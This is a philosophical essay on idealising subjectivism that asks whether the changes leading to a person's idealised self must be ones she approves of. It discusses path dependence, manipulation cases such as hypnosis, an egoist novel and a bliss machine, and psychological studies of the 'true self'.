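# Must the route to an idealised self be one the actual person approves of?

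## Idealised selves and the question of approval

Many philosophers hold that what is good for a person, or what she has reason to do, depends on what an idealised version of her would want, one who knows more and reasons without mistakes. Many things could change what she wants on the way to becoming this idealised self, including learning, reflection, persuasion and direct alteration of the brain. Philosophers still disagree about whether these changes must be ones the actual person approves of.

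Theories look past actual desires because actual desires can rest on mistakes. In the standard example, from Bernard Williams's *Internal and external reasons* (1981), a man wants a gin and tonic and believes that the petrol in front of him is gin. Williams denies that the man has a reason to mix it with tonic and drink it. One consideration on the other side is that, if he does drink it, his desire and belief explain his action just as they would if it were gin. But Williams thinks it is very odd to say that the man has a reason to drink petrol, and natural to say that he only thinks he has. On Williams's rule, a desire gives no reason if it depends on a false belief, or if the person is wrong that the action would help to satisfy it. Either condition can apply here, depending on how one describes what the man wants. His desire for the contents of the bottle depends on a false belief. His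 desire for gin does not, but drinking from this bottle will do nothing to satisfy it.

Correcting that error doesn't change the man's aim, since he still wants gin. But Williams thinks deliberation can also change a person's aims. In his view, a person has a reason to do something only if it serves something in their "motivational set", which includes loyalties, projects and patterns of emotional reaction as well as desires. Someone may lose a desire after imagining more concretely what fulfilling it would be like, or may acquire a new one, either alone or through other people's persuasion. A man who drops his plan to take up farming after a friend describes the winters may never have believed anything false about farming. It is therefore harder to say that he was making a mistake than that the petrol drinker was, and harder to say at what point the friend would have gone too far.

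### Railton's account of a person's good

Idealising subjectivism is the view that something has value for a person because she would have a certain attitude towards it if she were idealised. Versions of the view differ over which attitude matters (desire or judgement, for example) and how the person is improved. The most common improvement is full information, which means that the idealised self vividly knows every fact relevant to the choice. Norlin (1995), reviewing a paper by the philosopher Connie Rosati, describes this requirement as a full understanding, both imaginative and intellectual, of one's situation and the various ways one's life might go.

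Peter Railton (1986) develops a detailed version in *Moral Realism*. He imagines giving an actual individual, A, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, together with full information about his body, psychology, circumstances and history and about the laws that govern them. The resulting individual, A+, also makes no mistakes about means to ends. A+ considers what he would want A to want, supposing he were to find himself in A's actual condition. Something is good for A if and only if it would satisfy an interest that A+ picks out in this way. Railton summarises a person's good as roughly "what he would want himself to seek if he knew what he were doing".

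Peter Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels miserable in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, which he cannot tell by introspection, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, his fully informed self, knows this. Lonnie-Plus also knows how distasteful Lonnie would find clear liquids and how much good they would do him, and would want Lonnie to drink them. So clear liquids are good for Lonnie, whatever he actually wants.

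Railton's account does not quite fit the definition of idealising subjectivism. A strict idealising subjectivist would say that the liquids are good for Lonnie because Lonnie-Plus would want him to drink them. Railton says that facts about Lonnie's constitution and situation make the liquids good for him, and that these facts also explain why Lonnie-Plus would want him to drink them. This difference matters less here than it seems to, because Railton identifies the relevant facts as the ones that A+ would draw on in forming his view. A different A+ might pick out different facts, so one still needs to know which A+ is the right one.

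### Advice and example

Railton asks what A+ wants for A, rather than what A+ wants for himself, because idealising A may change A's interests. A+ wants no more information, for instance, because he already has it all, but A may need some badly.

*Ideal Self In Non-Ideal Circumstances* (Sušnik, 2017) discusses an example that the philosopher Michael Smith took from Gary Watson. A squash player who cannot bear losing has just lost, and he wants to hit his opponent with his racket. If he were calm and rational, he would want to walk over and shake the man's hand. But if he walks over in his current state, he may well hit him. His idealised self, knowing this, would advise him to keep away until he has cooled down. Smith distinguishes the example model, on which one should do what one's idealised self would do, from the advice model, on which one should do what that self would advise. Only the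 advice model gives the sensible answer here, which is that the player should keep away.

Robert Johnson pointed out a problem with the advice model. Suppose a man wakes up convinced that he is James Bond. His idealised self would advise him to see a doctor, but he cannot act on the reason behind that advice without recognising that he is deluded. He might end up in the hospital for some other reason. This is a serious problem for Williams, who thinks that a reason must be something a person could act on. Sušnik raises a further doubt. If the adviser needs only knowledge and good reasoning, any neutral observer who has both could do the job, so it is unclear why the adviser should be the person's own idealised self. An idealising subjectivist will presumably reply that the adviser's wants must grow out of the wants of the person advised, or the theory turns into rule by experts. That reply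 depends on how the adviser's wants develop from the person's.

### The worry about alienation

Another of Railton's 1986 papers, *Facts and Values*, contains a well-known statement of the demand that a person's good be recognisably hers. Railton writes that what is intrinsically valuable for someone must connect with what that person would find compelling or attractive to some degree, at least if they were rational and aware. It would be "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good", he says, to suppose that it might fail to engage them in any such way. Fanciullo's *Alienation, Engagement, and Welfare* illustrates the point with Ann, whose job feels tedious and meaningless, whose family is manipulative, and whose religion only shames her. A theory on which all three were still good in themselves for Ann would describe a good that fails to engage her.

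Philosophers who share this reaction disagree about what it requires. On Dale Dorsey's formulation, a thing can be good for someone only if she takes some suitable valuing attitude towards it. Fanciullo finds this too strong, because infants and cats do not seem able to value anything, yet health is good for them. A person whose days are full of enjoyment also surely gets something out of life, even if she does not value enjoyment. He requires only some positive feeling in connection with the thing. Hawkins (2019), in *Internalism and Prudential Value*, distinguishes between present and future goods. A good that a person has now must be able to elicit a positive response from her now, but a good that she might have later need not appeal to her in advance. Hawkins thinks the goods hardest for a person to see are those she can reach only by changing aspects of herself, so her best choice may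 be one she does not recognise as good at all.

Whether Railton's account of a person's good meets the demand depends on how we read his qualification, "at least if he were rational and aware". If it is enough that A+ is engaged, the account meets the demand easily, because A+ by definition wants the things in question for A. But if A would find A+ incomprehensible or repellent, the fact that A+ finds something compelling does little to stop A's supposed good from leaving A as cold as Ann's job leaves her. A is then alienated from that good because A is alienated from A+. Rosati's remedy is to require that the actual person, in ordinary good conditions for thinking, would care about what the idealised self wants.

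### End state and route

A theory can try to keep the idealised self within reach of the actual person by placing conditions on the end state or on the route. Conditions on the end state concern what the idealised self is like, such as how much it knows and how well it reasons. In principle, someone could check these without knowing anything about the idealised self's past. Conditions on the route concern the series of changes that leads from the actual person to the idealised self. Two selves might know all the same things, even though one learned them over years of reading and the other in a week from a single very gifted talker.

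Railton defines A+ almost entirely by the information and powers A would end up with, and leaves open how A would acquire them. In a footnote, however, he warns that giving a person all this information may disturb his psychology and so alter the interests one set out to measure. In another, he asks whether there is any definite answer to what A+ would want. He suggests that one could reach A+ through a sequence of small changes in belief, each with a fairly predictable effect on desire, as learning about the effects of milk would have on Lonnie's craving. He admits that this depends on a big "if", namely that the order of the changes makes no difference in the end. If the order matters, the same facts might produce idealised selves with different values, and a manipulator who told only truths could choose among them.

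In his last paper on the subject, which Sušnik quotes, Williams says that a person has a reason to do something only if there is a "sound deliberative route" to it from the motivations he already has. The person need not currently be able to take that route, since an unconscious obstacle may block it. Williams's formula also doesn't require the person to approve of the route.

### What approval could mean

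An approval constraint requires that a route counts only if the actual person approves of it, or would approve of it in specified conditions. "Approve" can mean at least four things. For example, a young man from a strict religious community is wondering whether to spend three years at a university. He would learn a great deal about the history of his faith, but he knows that many who go come back having lost their faith.

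He may simply want to go, even if he believes the place will ruin him. He may judge that going would improve him and still dread it, as people dread an operation they think they need. He may trust the procedure, meaning that he thinks open study and argument are a good way to arrive at convictions and will stand by whatever they produce, without knowing what that will be. Or he may accept the result as himself, meaning that if he could meet the man who would come home, he would recognise that man's life as a continuation of his own and let that man speak for him.

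Requiring that the person want the change is the easiest constraint to satisfy, but it is also the easiest to doubt, since the want may rest on a mistake like the one about petrol. Requiring that the person judge the change an improvement seems more secure, but it presupposes a standard of improvement, which is what idealising subjectivism introduces the idealised self to supply. Trust in the procedure has the advantage that a person can have it without foreseeing the outcome. Accepting the result requires some acquaintance with it, and a fully informed self may be more than an ordinary person can take in. Trust in the procedure can also conflict with acceptance of the result. If the young man trusts open study but recoils from the unbeliever it would make of him, he has to decide whether the recoil is evidence against the procedure or one of the prejudices he was hoping to lose.

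Railton's explanation of why anyone should listen to A+ seems to rely on trust. Suppose a woman wants something and wonders whether it is really part of her good. Railton says her worry would presumably ease if she learned that, with full information and rationality, she would still want herself to want it, and would grow if she learned the opposite. This is plausible so long as she thinks of the informed self as herself without her ignorance, but much less plausible if she also learns that this self came about through methods she regards as brainwashing. If such a self rejected what she wants, she would learn more about the methods than about whether what she wants is good for her.

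### Three positions on the route

The simplest position is that the route needs nobody's approval. The idealised self has authority because it knows more and reasons better, and a person's objections to becoming it may be among the errors that idealising removes. If the man with the petrol refused to let anyone test the bottle, he would still have no reason to drink from it. Hawkins's point about goods that a person can reach only through a great change also supports this position, since someone who cannot yet see such a good may well disapprove of the route to it.

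Defenders of an approval constraint reply that an idealised self speaks for a person only if she approves of how it came about. They can accept the petrol case, because the man himself would want to know what is in the bottle. They are concerned about changes to a person's aims, where no independent fact would show that the person was wrong. They have to say which of the four attitudes they require and in what conditions the person must hold it. They also have to require approval from the actual person rather than from the idealised self, because converts usually approve of their conversions, and a great many routes would pass if that kind of approval counted.

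A theory can also reject the approval constraint and still limit the route in another way, for instance by ruling out manipulation or by allowing only changes that come about through reasoning. Williams's sound deliberative route is a limit of this sort. Such a limit would exclude the brainwasher without letting a stubborn person block her own improvement. Whether a theory is entitled to one depends partly on why it idealises at all, a challenge David Enoch has put to all idealising views. It also depends on whether anyone can explain how manipulation differs from honest persuasion without appealing to what the person herself would accept.

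## Whether every route leads to the same idealised self

If every way of fully informing a person left her with the same wants, a theory could rule out some routes without changing what is good for her, as long as it allowed at least one. Railton's "big if" about the order of the changes therefore needs testing. If it fails, there is path dependence, meaning that the same information or experiences leave a person with different values when she meets them in a different order or form.

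The order in which someone learns facts seems to matter in some cases. Suppose the young man from the strict religious community does go to university, and learns two things about the elders at home. They once covered up a theft by one of their own, and they went hungry one winter so that poor families outside the community could eat. If he hears about the theft first, he may take the charity for an attempt to buy goodwill. If he hears about the charity first, he may take the cover-up for a lapse by decent men. Either way, he ends up knowing both facts. We can treat learning each fact as a function, f or g, from his values beforehand to his values afterwards. If he starts with values v, the order is irrelevant only if f(g(v)) = g(f(v)), and the definition of full information doesn't guarantee that.

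Railton could answer that the young man isn't fully informed yet. Once he learns what the elders were thinking that winter, he will know whether they were buying goodwill. This is a good answer about their motives. But even if he knows their motives perfectly, he may still have to decide how much loyalty he owes to people who did both things, and the order in which he learned about those things could affect that decision too.

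### Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), the philosopher Richard Brandt is unusually definite about how information should reach a person. He calls a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", and irrational otherwise. In this therapy, the person confronts the desire by repeatedly representing relevant information to himself, in an ideally vivid way and at an appropriate time. A smoker might picture the damage to his lungs again and again, perhaps each time he reaches for a cigarette. Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires* that Brandt took from real psychotherapy only the parts that present facts and logic. He excluded the influence of anyone's prestige, evaluative language (such as calling the smoker's habit disgusting), outside rewards and punishments, and artificially induced states such as relaxation,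 because any of them could introduce values.

Brandt thus restricts the route without asking whether the person approves of it. Repetition may also weaken the effects of order, because by the fiftieth round the young man has met each of the two facts about the elders both before and after the other. But repetition can't do this if his first reaction has already fixed how he takes in everything that follows.

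A further difficulty is how much therapy a person must undergo. Brandt accepts that some desires, firmly learned at an early age, may resist any amount of it, and that these count as rational on his definition. Sennett thinks this gives the wrong result for an alcoholic who goes on drinking after losing his family, his job and his friends. The opposite danger is that intense enough treatment would extinguish desires nobody wants to call irrational. Brandt answers, in a passage Adrian Piper quotes in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, that a desire is irrational only to the extent that repeated self-stimulation "would actually diminish it". Piper replies that the word "would" keeps the test hypothetical, so Brandt has not separated what would happen from what could conceivably happen. Brandt still has to specify which imagined course of treatment counts, because a desire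 that survives a mild course may not survive a harsh one.

Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, objects that a fact's effect on a person's desires depends on how he represents it. In one of Brandt's examples, a Harvard professor is considering a post in Los Angeles, and Brandt advises him to ask what he would prefer after cognitive psychotherapy. Suppose the new post comes with a long drive to work. The professor could learn about the drive from a table of average journey times, from a film of the motorway at rush hour, or by doing it himself for a week. The film is more vivid than the table but shows only one morning, while the table covers the whole year but may not move him. It is hard to say which representation is ideal. Brandt might choose whichever gives the drive its proper weight, but he would then need to know what that weight is, and he excludes value judgements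 from the process. He could also let the professor use every form in turn, but that brings back the problem of order and adds the problem of how long to spend on each.

Vividness may also mislead. In *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), Allan Gibbard doubts that representing the facts more vividly always brings a person closer to wanting what it makes sense to want. A man who kept clearly in mind what was going on in his companions' stomachs might lose all desire to eat with other people. An honest official might accept a bribe if he dwelt on everything the money could buy. Neither seems to be making a mistake when he puts such thoughts aside. A defender of Brandt can say that the official should picture the harm of corruption just as vividly, and that picturing every side fully will restore the balance. But a new car is much easier to picture than a slow decline in public trust, so equal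 effort would not produce equal vividness.

Velleman has a broader objection, which also applies to Railton. Nobody can know everything, so a person who did would need a significantly different psychological makeup. Many different alterations might make this possible, and the resulting people might want different things. So the question of what someone would want if she knew everything has several answers. A theorist can choose one alteration, but needs some reason other than liking its results.

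### Knowing many lives from the inside

To say which life is best for a person, her idealised self has to compare the lives she could lead, which requires knowing what each would be like for her. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that this is unworkable. He considers several ways the idealised self might gain this knowledge.

The idealised self might learn about each life from an accurate description instead of living it. Sobel objects that some experiences yield information that a person can get only by having them. Someone with no children can read a great deal about parenthood and, on this view, still not know what it would be like for her. *Against utilitarianism*, the essayist Gwern's summary of the debate over Sobel's paper, cites a 2006 thesis by Anton Tupa, who finds it hard to see how knowing what something is like is evaluative in any important sense.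 If Tupa is right, good descriptions may be enough, but Velleman's worry about form would apply to all of them, because a description has to use some words rather than others.

The idealised self might instead live each life in turn and remember the earlier ones. But those memories would change the later lives. In one of his possible lives, the young man is a believer who never leaves home and never seriously doubts. If his idealised self has already lived as an atheist in a large city, it cannot find out what the believer's life is like, because the believer has no such memories. Living the believer's life first helps with this pair but not in general, since many lives are partly shaped by what the person living them has never known.

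Temporary amnesia would solve that problem. The idealised self would forget everything else while living each life, then recover all its memories to compare the lives. Sobel objects that even then, the idealised self may judge the lives differently at different times, with nothing to show which judgement is correct. Gwern's outline lists two possible replies. One is that some procedure could combine the judgements into a correct one, but nobody has specified the procedure. The other is that a fully informed self would agree with itself at every time, but this assumes the convergence in dispute.

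In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist gives a simpler, everyday example of the same problem. Someone considering marriage knows that she will prefer being unmarried if she marries, and being married if she stays single. Even though she can predict her preferences, they give her no stable standard for choosing. If an idealised self's preferences also change with the life it has most recently lived, experiencing more lives will not make them stable.

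Gwern thinks Sobel's argument demands too much because it requires an idealised self that never errs, a standard Gwern suggests no judge of any kind could meet. A judge that may sometimes be wrong can have incomplete information and even contradict itself occasionally. This is a fair defence of the idealised self as a source of advice, but it helps an idealising subjectivist less. If two equally well-informed versions of a person disagree, the subjectivist has no further fact about the person's good to show which one has erred.

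### What the idealised self would have to be like

Sobel's diagnosis, quoted by Murphy (1999), is that the limitations which full information removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, develops a similar thought into an argument about personality. In Norlin's account of it, someone who decides whether to live as a sympathetic person or as a stubbornly obtuse one is also deciding which of her sensitivities will grow and which will wither. Choosing between liquorice and peach ice cream is different, because eating the liquorice doesn't change a person's tastes.

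Rosati argues that fully appreciating either life requires already being a certain sort of person. A sympathetic person will notice slights and embarrassments that an obtuse one never registers, and may be unable to feel how comfortable it is not to notice them. An idealised self that could fully appreciate both lives would have to change its character so freely that it had no character of its own, so it would have no standpoint from which to prefer either. With a settled character it could choose again, but its choice would partly reflect which character it had. The route would then matter a great deal, because it determines which of the person's traits survive.

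Norlin points out that Rosati does not prove such a being impossible and can only insist that trying to imagine one leads to vexing problems. Some people also seem to manage a small part of what Rosati thinks cannot be done. A woman who was callous at twenty and is kind at fifty may remember quite accurately what her callousness was like, and may have a firm view about which life is better. But she cannot easily show that her view owes nothing to her being kind now, because she is comparing the two lives as the person she has become.

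Norlin suggests requiring only that the idealised self know all that the person is capable of knowing, and thinks Rosati might accept such an account. Murphy also suggests that a theory that requires less information might escape Sobel's and Rosati's objections. But a weaker requirement may make path dependence worse. A woman may be able to read any book in a large library, but not all of them. If she only has to know as much as she can, many different selections of books would meet the requirement, and different selections might leave her with different values.

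Loeb (1995) objects to idealising with either limited or unlimited information. Brandt limits his therapy to the information available, which Loeb says makes a person's good depend implausibly on the science of her day. A patient whose doctors all wrongly believed in bloodletting might have had a rational desire to be bled, but it would be odd to conclude that the bleeding was good for him. Railton avoids this problem by including all the facts. But the idealised self then needs many lifetimes to learn enough, and Loeb points out that going through the same lives repeatedly might leave it bored, bitter or indifferent. Its wants might then reflect its boredom more than anything about the person it advises.

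Gwern replies that Loeb is treating a hypothetical being like a tired human, and that a sufficiently powerful mind would not have these problems. When Loeb appeals to the laws of psychology, Gwern answers that they describe only one of the many kinds of mind physics allows. That seems right, and it makes full information easier to conceive. But it doesn't show that every route leads to the same idealised self, because there are many ways to build a mind that doesn't get bored, and the builder would have to decide which of the person's other dispositions to keep.

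### Reasons to expect agreement

Michael Smith expects much more agreement than these arguments suggest. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), he holds that fully rational people would converge in what they want done in any given circumstances, and that people take this for granted when they argue about reasons. He also points to disputes that argument has helped to settle, such as the one over slavery. His claim covers people who start with quite different desires, so if it is true, two routes from the same starting point should end in the same desires.

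The historical evidence for convergence is encouraging but hard to interpret. Slavery lost its defenders through argument, but also through wars, new laws and the deaths of people who never changed their minds. People who argue with each other also usually share a good deal already, including ideas about what counts as a good argument, so their agreement doesn't show that people informed in very different ways would agree too. Still, it shows that some deep disagreements are less permanent than they look, so we can't infer that two people's idealised selves would differ just because their actual selves do.

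Convergence is most plausible where the person is finding out how something feels. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) supposes that he would love the taste of pineapple if he tried it. Reading about the fruit or tasting a mango first would probably make little difference. A thesis that Gwern summarises tries to extend this to whole lives. The idealised self ranks lives by how satisfying they feel from the inside, comparing them in pairs and using a points system to handle near-ties. Two idealised selves who had been through the same experiences should produce much the same ranking. But agreement is easier here because the question has changed from which life to want for the actual person to how satisfying each life feels. Two selves could agree that a monk's life feels calmer than a surgeon's and still disagree about which to want for the person they advise.

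It is also difficult in practice to discover what a fully informed person would prefer. In *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, Fumagalli (2025) sets out to answer, among other objections, the claim that reconstructing such preferences is unfeasible. But path dependence would remain a problem even if reconstruction were easy, because someone who could follow every route might find that they led to different idealised selves.

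Defenders of idealising can therefore fall back on a weaker claim, that partial agreement is enough. One commenter on Gwern's outline notes that a definition of baldness can leave some heads unclassified without being a worse definition. In the same way, if some well-informed versions of a person recommend one life and others recommend another, it may be reasonable to say that neither life is better for her. The versions may also agree on some questions. The young man's possible idealised selves might disagree about whether he should keep his faith, but all want him not to lend his savings to a swindler. He might then do better by deferring to any one of them than relying on his present opinions.

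Relying on agreement among the idealised selves is sensible for many choices, but it has two weaknesses. First, the selves are likely to agree most about cases like the swindler, where the person is wrong about a fact, and least about what to care about. Changes in what the person cares about are the ones that worry defenders of an approval constraint. Second, the amount of agreement depends on which selves are included. Including those produced by drugs and brainwashing may leave no agreement even about the swindler, but excluding them already limits the route.

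### How much divergence the dispute needs

An approval constraint can change what a theory counts as good for a person even if her idealised selves agree about most things. It does so if two routes meet all the theory's other conditions, she approves of only one of them, and they lead to selves that want different things for her on even one important matter. If the young man's fully informed selves disagree about his faith, and he approves only of the routes that lead to one side, then the constraint changes what is good for him, even if those selves agree about money and health.

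Anyone who dismisses the constraint by appealing to convergence has a harder case to make, because they need agreement on every important matter and across every route their theory permits, including any arranged to manipulate the person. The arguments of Velleman, Sobel and Rosati show that full information, as Brandt and Railton describe it, doesn't guarantee agreement, and that several ways of securing agreement involve an unstated choice of character or method. They don't show how often a real person's idealised selves would disagree with one another, since nobody has been fully informed.

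Too much divergence would also cause trouble for the constraint, because the routes a person approves of might lead to different selves, and she would need some way to choose among them. The constraint could still matter even if every route led to the same self. If she approved of none of the routes, a strict approval constraint would leave her with no idealised self, while under a theory without the constraint, she should listen to a self she rejects.

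## The manipulation objection

If different routes lead to different idealised selves, whoever controls the route can choose which self a person ends up with. The main argument for an approval constraint starts from this possibility and is directed at unconstrained accounts, which set conditions on what the idealised self knows and how well it reasons, but none on how it came to be that way.

1. An unconstrained account admits any route that ends in a self meeting its stated conditions.
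2. Some of those routes change the person's values by manipulating her.
3. The self that such a route produces is stable and approves of itself.
4. The actual person would not accept that self as herself.
5. So what that self wants has no authority over her, and does not settle what is good for her.

To get from the first four steps to the fifth, we must also assume that a self has authority over a person only if she would accept it as herself. This is already very close to an approval constraint. Someone who doubts the constraint could grant all four premises and say that the person is just being obstinate. He could also reach the conclusion directly from premise 2 if he thinks manipulation removes a self's authority regardless of how anyone feels about it. The objection would then support a ban on manipulation without requiring approval. So the cases have to convince us both that manipulated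 selves lack authority and that they lack it because the person refuses to accept them.

### Hypnosis, surgery and indoctrination

Rosati's examples of suspect routes include hypnosis, brain surgery and indoctrination. Suppose a nurse loves her work and has never cared much about money. A hypnotist puts her in a trance, teaches her every fact relevant to her choices, and also plants a love of wealth. The woman who wakes up knows all these facts, reasons perfectly, and is quite happy with her new love of wealth. She wants the nurse to leave the hospital and go into property. The case supports premise 2, since the hypnotist plainly manipulated her, and it makes premise 3 easy to believe.

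The hypnotist case gives less support to premise 1. Railton could say that only part of what the hypnotist did counts as idealising. On his account, idealising gives the actual person more information and reasoning ability, but not a love of wealth, so the woman who wakes up isn't the idealised nurse.

Surgery is harder to dismiss in this way. If Velleman is right that nobody could know everything without a different psychological makeup, then full information requires some surgery, or something like it. The surgeon has to decide how the nurse's enormous new memory connects with her emotions, and might connect it so that facts about money excite her slightly more than facts about patients. Nobody could catch this by comparing her with an unaltered but fully informed nurse, because an unaltered nurse cannot hold the information. The surgeon therefore cannot add the information and change nothing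 else, which makes premise 1 look much safer.

Indoctrination works partly by controlling what people hear. A sect might keep a girl from reading any books but its own, have her recite its creed every morning, and punish her when she expresses doubts. Full information would undo the first, since her idealised self has read the other books, but it might not undo the effects of the reciting and the punishment. Brandt accepted that some desires learned early in life resist any amount of exposure to the facts. But the case supports premise 4 only if the indoctrination is part of the route. If the sect indoctrinated her before the idealising began, the actual person is already a believer, and she will gladly accept a believing self as her own.

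### A novel that makes people egoists

Suppose a novel regularly turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. An altruist learns, to her dismay, that it would have the same effect on her. Should her idealised self have read it?

This case supports premise 1 better than hypnosis does. A theorist can't dismiss the novel as unnecessary, because its contents and the experience of reading it are among the things there are to know. If Sobel is right that descriptions cannot replace some experiences, the idealised self may have to read the book itself, not just a description of it.

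Premise 2 is now the doubtful one. Before reading the novel, the altruist thinks it is a clever piece of corruption. Afterwards, she would think it was the first honest book about human life she had read. She can be certain that her opinion would change and still not know which opinion is right, just as a man who knows he will be furious by the evening doesn't yet know whether he will have good reason to be.

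The egoist novel may have a charming narrator and make all its generous characters fools, which sounds like manipulation. But novels that make their readers kinder also have charming narrators, and their authors also decide who will look foolish. Someone who comes to hate workhouses by reading *Oliver Twist* hasn't weighed any statistics. If the egoist novel manipulates its readers and *Oliver Twist* does not, something other than their shared techniques must explain the difference.

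### The bliss machine

Another case involves a machine that produces intense bliss. People who spend time in it tend to conclude that being in it is the best thing in life, because their brains receive such a strong reward signal. A woman who currently ranks her friends and her work above pleasure learns that she would reach the same conclusion if she used the machine.

The machine seems to support premise 2 more strongly than the novel does, because it offers her nothing like a reason. Yet the signal could be the same kind she gets from travel, good food or falling in love. If a week in the Alps left her with a passion for walking, nobody would call that manipulation.

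The machine might teach her what extreme bliss feels like, and it might also leave her with a craving. In principle, she could keep the knowledge and lose the craving. We could take her out, wait until the craving had faded, and ask her again. If she still thought that nothing else compared, it would be more plausible that she had learned something. A former heroin user may remember exactly how good the drug felt and still want nothing more to do with it. But an enthusiast for the machine will say that her memory no longer captures the experience well, and that the craving was part of what the bliss was like. A theorist then has to decide whether the idealised self should rely on its memory or return to the machine, and more facts about the machine would not settle the question.

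Premise 4 is also less secure here than it looks. The woman already likes pleasure, so the self that comes out of the machine wants much more of something she wants now. People who have repeatedly quit smoking and relapsed may recognise a self like that. She could recognise it too and still refuse to let it speak for her, but premise 4 supports the argument only if that refusal is enough.

### Galaxy Joe

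One thought experiment takes the demand for full information literally. It imagines that a man called Joe has an idealised self, "galaxy Joe", with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe most wants to create a world in which countless tiny mirrored machines bounce light between them in extremely complex patterns. He cannot explain what is good about this world, because the explanation uses concepts that won't fit into a human brain. He can only compare it to happiness, though he admits that probably nothing in it would be conscious. Joe could create a world of happy puppies instead, but galaxy Joe warns him that this would be a dreadful mistake.

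The case does not require anyone to have manipulated Joe. Every step towards galaxy Joe could have consisted of learning something true, and Joe could have been eager to take each one. So the case does not support premise 2. It supports a claim slightly weaker than premise 4, that Joe cannot tell whether to accept galaxy Joe as himself, since galaxy Joe's concerns mean nothing to Joe. If Joe trusts the procedure anyway, an approval constraint that required only trust would admit galaxy Joe.

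Someone can still have authority even if we can't understand them. A five-year-old cannot see why her adult self will be glad of the piano lessons, though her parents reasonably give some weight to what that adult will think. But if someone could enlarge a dog's mind until it knew everything, few owners would consult the result about what to do with the dog. It is unclear which case is closer to Joe's. Parents can ask plenty of adults who were once children about piano lessons, while Joe has nobody to ask, so he has a reason to be cautious about galaxy Joe's advice. That doesn't show that the advice is wrong.

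If galaxy Joe has no authority over Joe, manipulation can't be the only problem with unconstrained accounts, because a theory that ruled out all manipulation would still grant him authority. If he does have authority, then an idealised self can sometimes have authority over a person who doesn't accept it as her own.

### Would the manipulated self want to go back?

An idealising subjectivist can reply that a fully informed self would know how it came to have its values. Once the nurse's idealised self discovered where her love of wealth came from, she could discount it, or ask the hypnotist to remove it. Full information would then tend to undo the effects of manipulation, and premise 3 would be false.

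This probably works against much real manipulation. A student might throw himself into a political cause, then realise that he cares about it only because he wants to impress a friend. He drops it because he already thinks this is a bad reason for holding political views. Someone who leaves a sect after finding out how it recruited her may go through something similar. In both cases, the person still holds an older value that gives them reason to reject how they acquired the new one.

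A thorough manipulator would remove that old value first. The hypnotist could leave the nurse with no objection to hypnosis, or even grateful for it. The egoist novel may work without this step. Its reader knows that a book changed her, and that without it she would still be giving away a fifth of her salary. She could undo the change but doesn't want to, because it would cost her the money and she no longer sees what she would gain.

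Asking what the egoist would want for the altruist, as Railton does, does not help either. An egoist who imagined herself in the altruist's position would want the altruist to keep her own money.

A fully informed egoist would know that reading a different book first could have made her a saint, and this might unsettle her. Some people hold a conviction less firmly once they see how easily they might have had another. But a man can go on loving his home town even though he knows he would have loved another just as much if he had grown up there. Full information doesn't determine which way the egoist would react. Premise 3 therefore holds for thorough manipulation, which can produce a self-ratifying route, meaning one that the resulting self approves of.

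### Insight by definition

A bolder reply is to accept that the egoist approves of herself and deny that anything has gone wrong. On this view, a person whose new value survives full information has gained an insight into what matters to her, and it makes no sense to say that the novel captured her. Idealising subjectivism lends this some support. When a fiery speaker persuades someone that two and two make five, we can say that he misled her, because the right answer doesn't depend on what she ends up thinking. For a subjectivist, questions about what to value for its own sake have no right answer independent of what she ends up thinking. And if someone who knows all the facts has still gone wrong, it is hard to say what she missed.

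But this reply counts too much as insight. Suppose the altruist reads both the egoist novel and the life of a saint, and whichever she reads first convinces her for good. By this definition she gains an insight in either order, although in one case she concludes that the suffering of strangers is no concern of hers, and in the other that nothing matters more. An insight is normally something the person could have got wrong, and here no belief she ended up with would have counted as a mistake.

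Universal agreement wouldn't solve the problem either. Suppose an idea takes hold of everyone who encounters it, whatever precautions they take, and nobody can become fully informed without encountering it. All fully informed selves would then share the value it gave them. We could still reasonably suspect that they had caught this value like an infection rather than discovered it. Someone who believes that some things are valuable whatever anyone thinks of them can easily explain the suspicion, because the idea might be stopping people from seeing the value of those things. A subjectivist who shares the suspicion has to appeal to what people were like before they encountered the idea.

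We could easily check whether idealising had changed the values of a very simple mind. If a robot's only goal, making paperclips, were written on one line of its program, we could give the robot as much information as we liked and then check that line. A human being's values are spread across habits, feelings, principles and loyalties that often conflict. Subjectivists turned to idealising partly to find out what these add up to, so they can't begin with a list of the person's real values and check whether the route has preserved them. They need some other way to tell insight from capture, such as asking whether the actual person accepts the outcome, or whether the route worked by giving her reasons.

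### Experiments on the true self

According to Premise 4, the actual person would look at the manipulated self and think, "That isn't me." Many readers will have this reaction on the altruist's behalf when they imagine her after the novel. Psychologists have studied similar reactions by asking people about the "true self", the part of a person they regard as deepest and most authentic.

Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) found that people are more likely to see someone's true self in behaviour they consider morally good, and that their own moral values affect these judgements. Their first two studies had only 130 and 201 participants. Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated both with 803 Americans. Participants read short stories about a person very different from themselves whose behaviour had changed. In the first study, each participant read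 about four changes for the better, four for the worse and four neutral ones, such as a new preference for cats. They said whether each change came from the person's true self, from a "surface self" learned from other people, or from neither.

On average, participants attributed 2.72 of the four good changes to the true self, compared with 2.14 of the bad ones and 1.46 of the neutral ones. When they rated how well the changed person reflected the true self on a nine-point scale, good changes averaged 6.81 and bad ones 5.23. The kind of change explained less of the variation in answers than in the original study (partial eta squared was 0.20 for the forced choice, against 0.39), but the difference between kinds was still clear.

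The second study used changes that people of different politics judge differently, such as an atheist becoming religious or someone who denied global warming starting to support the environment. Participants rated the idea that the change was the person's true self emerging. The 414 liberals gave it an average of 6.11 for liberal changes and 4.89 for conservative ones, while the 218 conservatives gave it 5.57 for liberal changes and 6.63 for conservative ones. This effect was much larger than in the original. It suggests that when the young man from the religious community comes home without his faith, whether people say he has lost or found himself will depend on what they think of faith.

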